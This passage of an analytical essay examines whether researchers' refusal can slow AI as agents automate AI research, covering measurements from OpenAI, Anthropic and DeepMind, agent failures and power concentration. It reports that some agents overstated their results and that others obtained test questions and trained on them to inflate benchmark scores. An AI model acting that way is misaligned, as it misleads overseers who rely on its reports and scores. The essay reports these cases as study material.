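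A union could give researchers more power than a petition, because it can call a strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", since their systems need constant maintenance. She may be right about large training runs, which can go wrong at any time and need experienced engineers to fix them. But the London staff are organising mainly against military uses, so they might win the right to refuse that work and still help build more capable models.

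### Jobs for Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, paid many of them to do peaceful research instead. Under a 1992 law, the United States also offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

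There is some evidence that this worked. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing to go. The grants may have changed their minds, but scientists who applied for Western money may already have been less interested in those countries.

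Governments could also pay AI researchers to do something else. Paying 2,000 people $1.3 million a year each, about what Anthropic spends per employee, would cost $2.6 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly four times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

But the Soviet scientists were easy to hire because their old employers could no longer pay them. AI companies can pay extremely well, and would respond by raising their offers and training new people. Generous payments for not building AI would also encourage more people to learn how to build it. The payments would do more good alongside a ban, when researchers had lost their jobs and companies could no longer legally hire them to build AI.

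## Does AI that does AI research end the scarcity?

Skilled people can slow AI by refusing to work on it, but only while companies need them. AI systems now write most of the code at some frontier companies and run many of the experiments, but people still choose most of the problems and judge most of the results. AI has therefore made some skills much less scarce, though not yet the ability to direct a project. If AI systems learn to direct projects too, whoever has the strongest models and the most chips could build advanced AI with very few people.

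### How much of the work AI does

Frontier companies measure automated AI research in different ways. OpenAI estimates how often its agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) finish what its researchers ask them to do (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development its model Claude had led. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's figure.

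| Company | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without human help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led under human supervision | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
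| Google DeepMind | Code changes that didn't need a person to steer or contribute | Not reported | About 12% (October 2026) |

The hours in OpenAI's measure are the time a person would need. OpenAI pointed out that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to hand over. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning.

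Anthropic's figure depends on what it means to lead a piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had done so. An earlier Anthropic survey is even harder to interpret. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that the company's Mythos Preview model had roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain what the staff thought they were estimating.

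Writing code faster speeds up research only so much. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and the other half deciding what to test and studying the results. Even if AI made coding instant, she could at most double her output, a limit that readers discussed under a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa about the speed-up at Anthropic. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

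1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, this gives 1.8. For a fourfold gain, AI would have to do at least three quarters of the work, even if it did its part instantly.

The most thorough outside assessment comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

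METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But the estimate of the new pace relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, and it falls to 1.4 times the old pace when METR includes models from other developers. METR had also noted in July that such indices lag, because a better research process affects scores only after the company has trained a model with it.

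Nobody outside can fully check the conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. One reason to take METR seriously is that its staff hadn't expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

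In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited one new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true. If improvements get harder to find each year, AI's help might only keep progress from slowing down. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting his company's models, and he gave no figure to compare with the October report.

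### What agents still do badly

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of it, so we can't infer much from their scores about whether they could have invented it.

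*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for chips. The original researchers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

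They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented machines that kept crashing. That surprised the study's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, so their ideas weren't the main problem either. But they dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments.

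A few of these failures look easy to fix, such as going over the page limit. The others come from poor judgment about which result would settle a question, when an idea deserves a better test, and whether the work is good enough to stop. A contributor can often rely on a colleague for these decisions, but a lead has to make them with far more money at stake. A company that abandoned a good training method after one small experiment might never find out that the method worked.

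Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers were clearly poor. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, but stronger models have come out since.

AI's judgment also shows signs of improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People probably choose worse than usual at difficult points, so the comparison may overstate Claude's judgment.

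The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the same faults as the human graders, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If a model can recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers had that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

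Frontier companies may also need less originality than conferences require. Agents already beat skilled people on some tasks with a clear score, such as making a small model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much frontier progress comes from such work. If most of it does, agents could speed up AI a great deal even if conferences still rejected every paper they wrote.

When a task has a clear score, agents sometimes cheat to raise it. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents had to post-train small models. By March 2026 the best agent had raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent when the models' own developers did the post-training. Some agents got hold of the test questions and trained on them. For now, people usually have to catch scores inflated in this way.

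### More valuable, less valuable or short of chips?

Skilled people could become more valuable because each of them directs many agents. A researcher who spends a fifth of her time choosing problems and judging results could direct five times as much research if agents did the rest of her work. According to gentic.news, Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which people still set the direction and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more.

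AI agents already do some of the work of AI research. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This fits the idea that agents multiply the effect of a person's skill, though experts may also take on projects that need more work.

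The opposite prediction is that agents will replace skilled people. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep its coding agents. We can use these answers to estimate what the agents are worth. If both losses would hurt equally, and if people and compute combine as in the earlier production function with *s* = 1, then compute has a weight *a* of about 0.59:

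a × ln(0.7) = (1 − a) × ln(0.6)

Losing 30 percent of compute would then cut research output to about 81 percent of its current level (0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.81). Losing the agents would reduce output by the same amount, so the agents must be raising it by about 23 percent (1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23). This is far less than the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. However, people aren't good at answering such hypothetical questions, and the two companies may differ.

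Forty percent of one's colleagues is still a lot to give up, which suggests that many researchers would rather work with agents than with some of the people around them. Agents also now provide some of the help that specialists used to give. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Hiring and pay in 2026 give little sign that experienced people are losing value. Anthropic hired mostly experienced researchers as it grew, and specialists in China with a few years' experience still routinely received offers of 10 million yuan a year.

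Chinese companies competed hard for a few new graduates, while other graduates could hardly get an interview. AI agents may explain some of the weak demand, but the recruiter Wei Xiaokang blamed the small number of companies still competing to build leading models. We can't infer much about 2027 from any of this, because Anthropic estimates that Claude led almost none of the company's research as recently as February, and companies take time to change how they hire.

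If agents replace beginners, they could make leads scarcer later. Monitoring a training run is the task OpenAI's agents do best, and it also teaches engineers to tell a harmless spike in the loss from a serious fault. A company that stops giving this work to junior staff saves money now but may have fewer people in five years who can lead a project. However, agents also let a beginner run many more experiments, and she may learn faster from choosing them than from fixing crashed machines.

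According to the third prediction, the main shortage will be of compute. Agents need chips to run on, and the experiments they propose need more. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that would be:

$2,400 × 250 = $600,000

$23,000 × 250 = $5,750,000

The heaviest users' agents would therefore cost over four times as much as an average Anthropic employee, at about $1.3 million a year, although running them costs OpenAI less than the list price. If use kept growing at the rate reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the median researcher would be using almost $10 million worth of agents a day within a year, so growth must slow or prices must collapse.

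Companies like Anthropic already spend far more on compute than on staff, which supports this prediction better than it supports replacement. But a company can be short of chips and leads at the same time. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that the need for data from real-world experiments could later hold research back too.

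The evidence from 2026 best fits a combination of the first and third predictions. People who can direct research are worth more because they have agents to direct, and companies increasingly need chips to make use of both the people and the agents. This could change quickly if agents acquired the judgment they now lack. Experienced leads would then be competing with agents that a company could copy as many times as it had chips to run them.

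### Building without the people

In 2024, ByteDance wanted to build a leading model and could pay for one, but it had to recruit people from other companies because the skill it needed couldn't be copied. An AI system with the skills of a good lead would have removed that obstacle. With such a system, many more companies and governments could build advanced AI, including some whose staff had never done it.

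Teams such as the one behind K2-Horizon have published their data, code and training logs, and agents can already do much of the engineering needed to repeat their work. Even before agents were this capable, OpenAI's Alex Paino thought five to ten people could rebuild GPT-4. A government with several thousand chips and a few competent engineers could probably now train a model that would have been near the frontier two or three years ago.

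Catching up with today's frontier is much harder. The latest methods are secret, the chips cost far more, and agents have not yet shown that they can invent comparable methods themselves. An outsider also needs access to good agents. A company that rents out its models can refuse a customer or limit what the models will do, and it may keep its best ones for its own staff.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this dependence. Nobody can withdraw a copy once it has been downloaded, and a skilled user can remove many of its safeguards. According to Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If open-weight models become good enough to direct research, groups that no company would accept as customers could use them to build more advanced AI.

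How much a four-month gap matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI improved twice as fast, a four-month gap would cover as much progress as an eight-month gap did before. The comparison also leaves out models that companies haven't released. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford guessed that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their AIs as members of the public do. Even with the same model, an outsider with a hundred chips couldn't run as many agents or experiments as a company with a hundred thousand.

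Open-weight models therefore help most where money and chips are available but experienced people are not. India's Sarvam AI, with access to about 4,000 advanced chips, could gain much more from a downloadable research agent than a small group with one server. This would reduce the power of the leading companies, but more organisations would have to be careful.

### Would refusal still matter?

If agents did most of the work, a walkout would have much less effect. In the earlier example, a project needed 150 of 2,000 able people, so more than 92.5 percent had to refuse before it ran short. If agents cut the number needed to 15, more than 99 percent would have to refuse. Because agents don't resign, companies could keep the work going with a few loyal staff.

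But the remaining people may have more influence for a while. If agents can do everything except choose directions and judge results, the few people who do that could hold up a lot of work by leaving together. Their agents might keep running experiments, but nobody could tell which results mattered. Researchers could use this influence only until agents learned to make such decisions.

Some of the people with this influence want to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same September weekend that OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research. One person in his position could probably change more at OpenAI than hundreds of junior staff. But the company could overrule him, and it would find it easier to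 go on without him if it needed few researchers.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that even a firm decision to hold back can have less effect than intended. The company restricted work on its Astra model after finding that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved most of those chips to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A refusal limited to the most dangerous systems could likewise free up people, agents and chips to improve other systems.

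### Fewer hands, more power

A large project needs the consent of many people, and any of them can object, leave or tell outsiders what is going on. If a few executives could direct thousands of agents instead, that check on their power would be gone. Frontier companies might also pull further ahead of everyone else. The Rundown AI points out that they can use new models in their own research before outsiders get access, and then spend heavily on running them. If this helps them build the next model sooner, a lead in one generation of models makes it easier to lead in the next.

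Secrecy would make such a company hard for outsiders to monitor. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access but kept most of the key evidence from the public. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, warned that automated AI research could cause major strategic surprise, although the experts there disagreed about how likely it was.

There are good reasons to doubt that one company would pull far ahead of the others. Several companies have capable agents, and rivals copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A limited supply of chips might also slow the leader while others caught up. These objections are strongest if progress keeps depending on ideas that leak, for example in job interviews, or that others can find for themselves. They are weaker if progress depends mainly on who can run the most agents and experiments, because a rival that learns the leader's methods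 still needs enough chips to match it.

Automation might make advanced AI easier to govern in one respect. Skilled people can move abroad or work in secret, but a project that replaced them with agents would need large data centres, which inspectors can find. OpenAI wants companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Rules that relied on watching a few thousand researchers would have to track chips instead, and would become less effective each year if better methods let agents do the same research with fewer chips.
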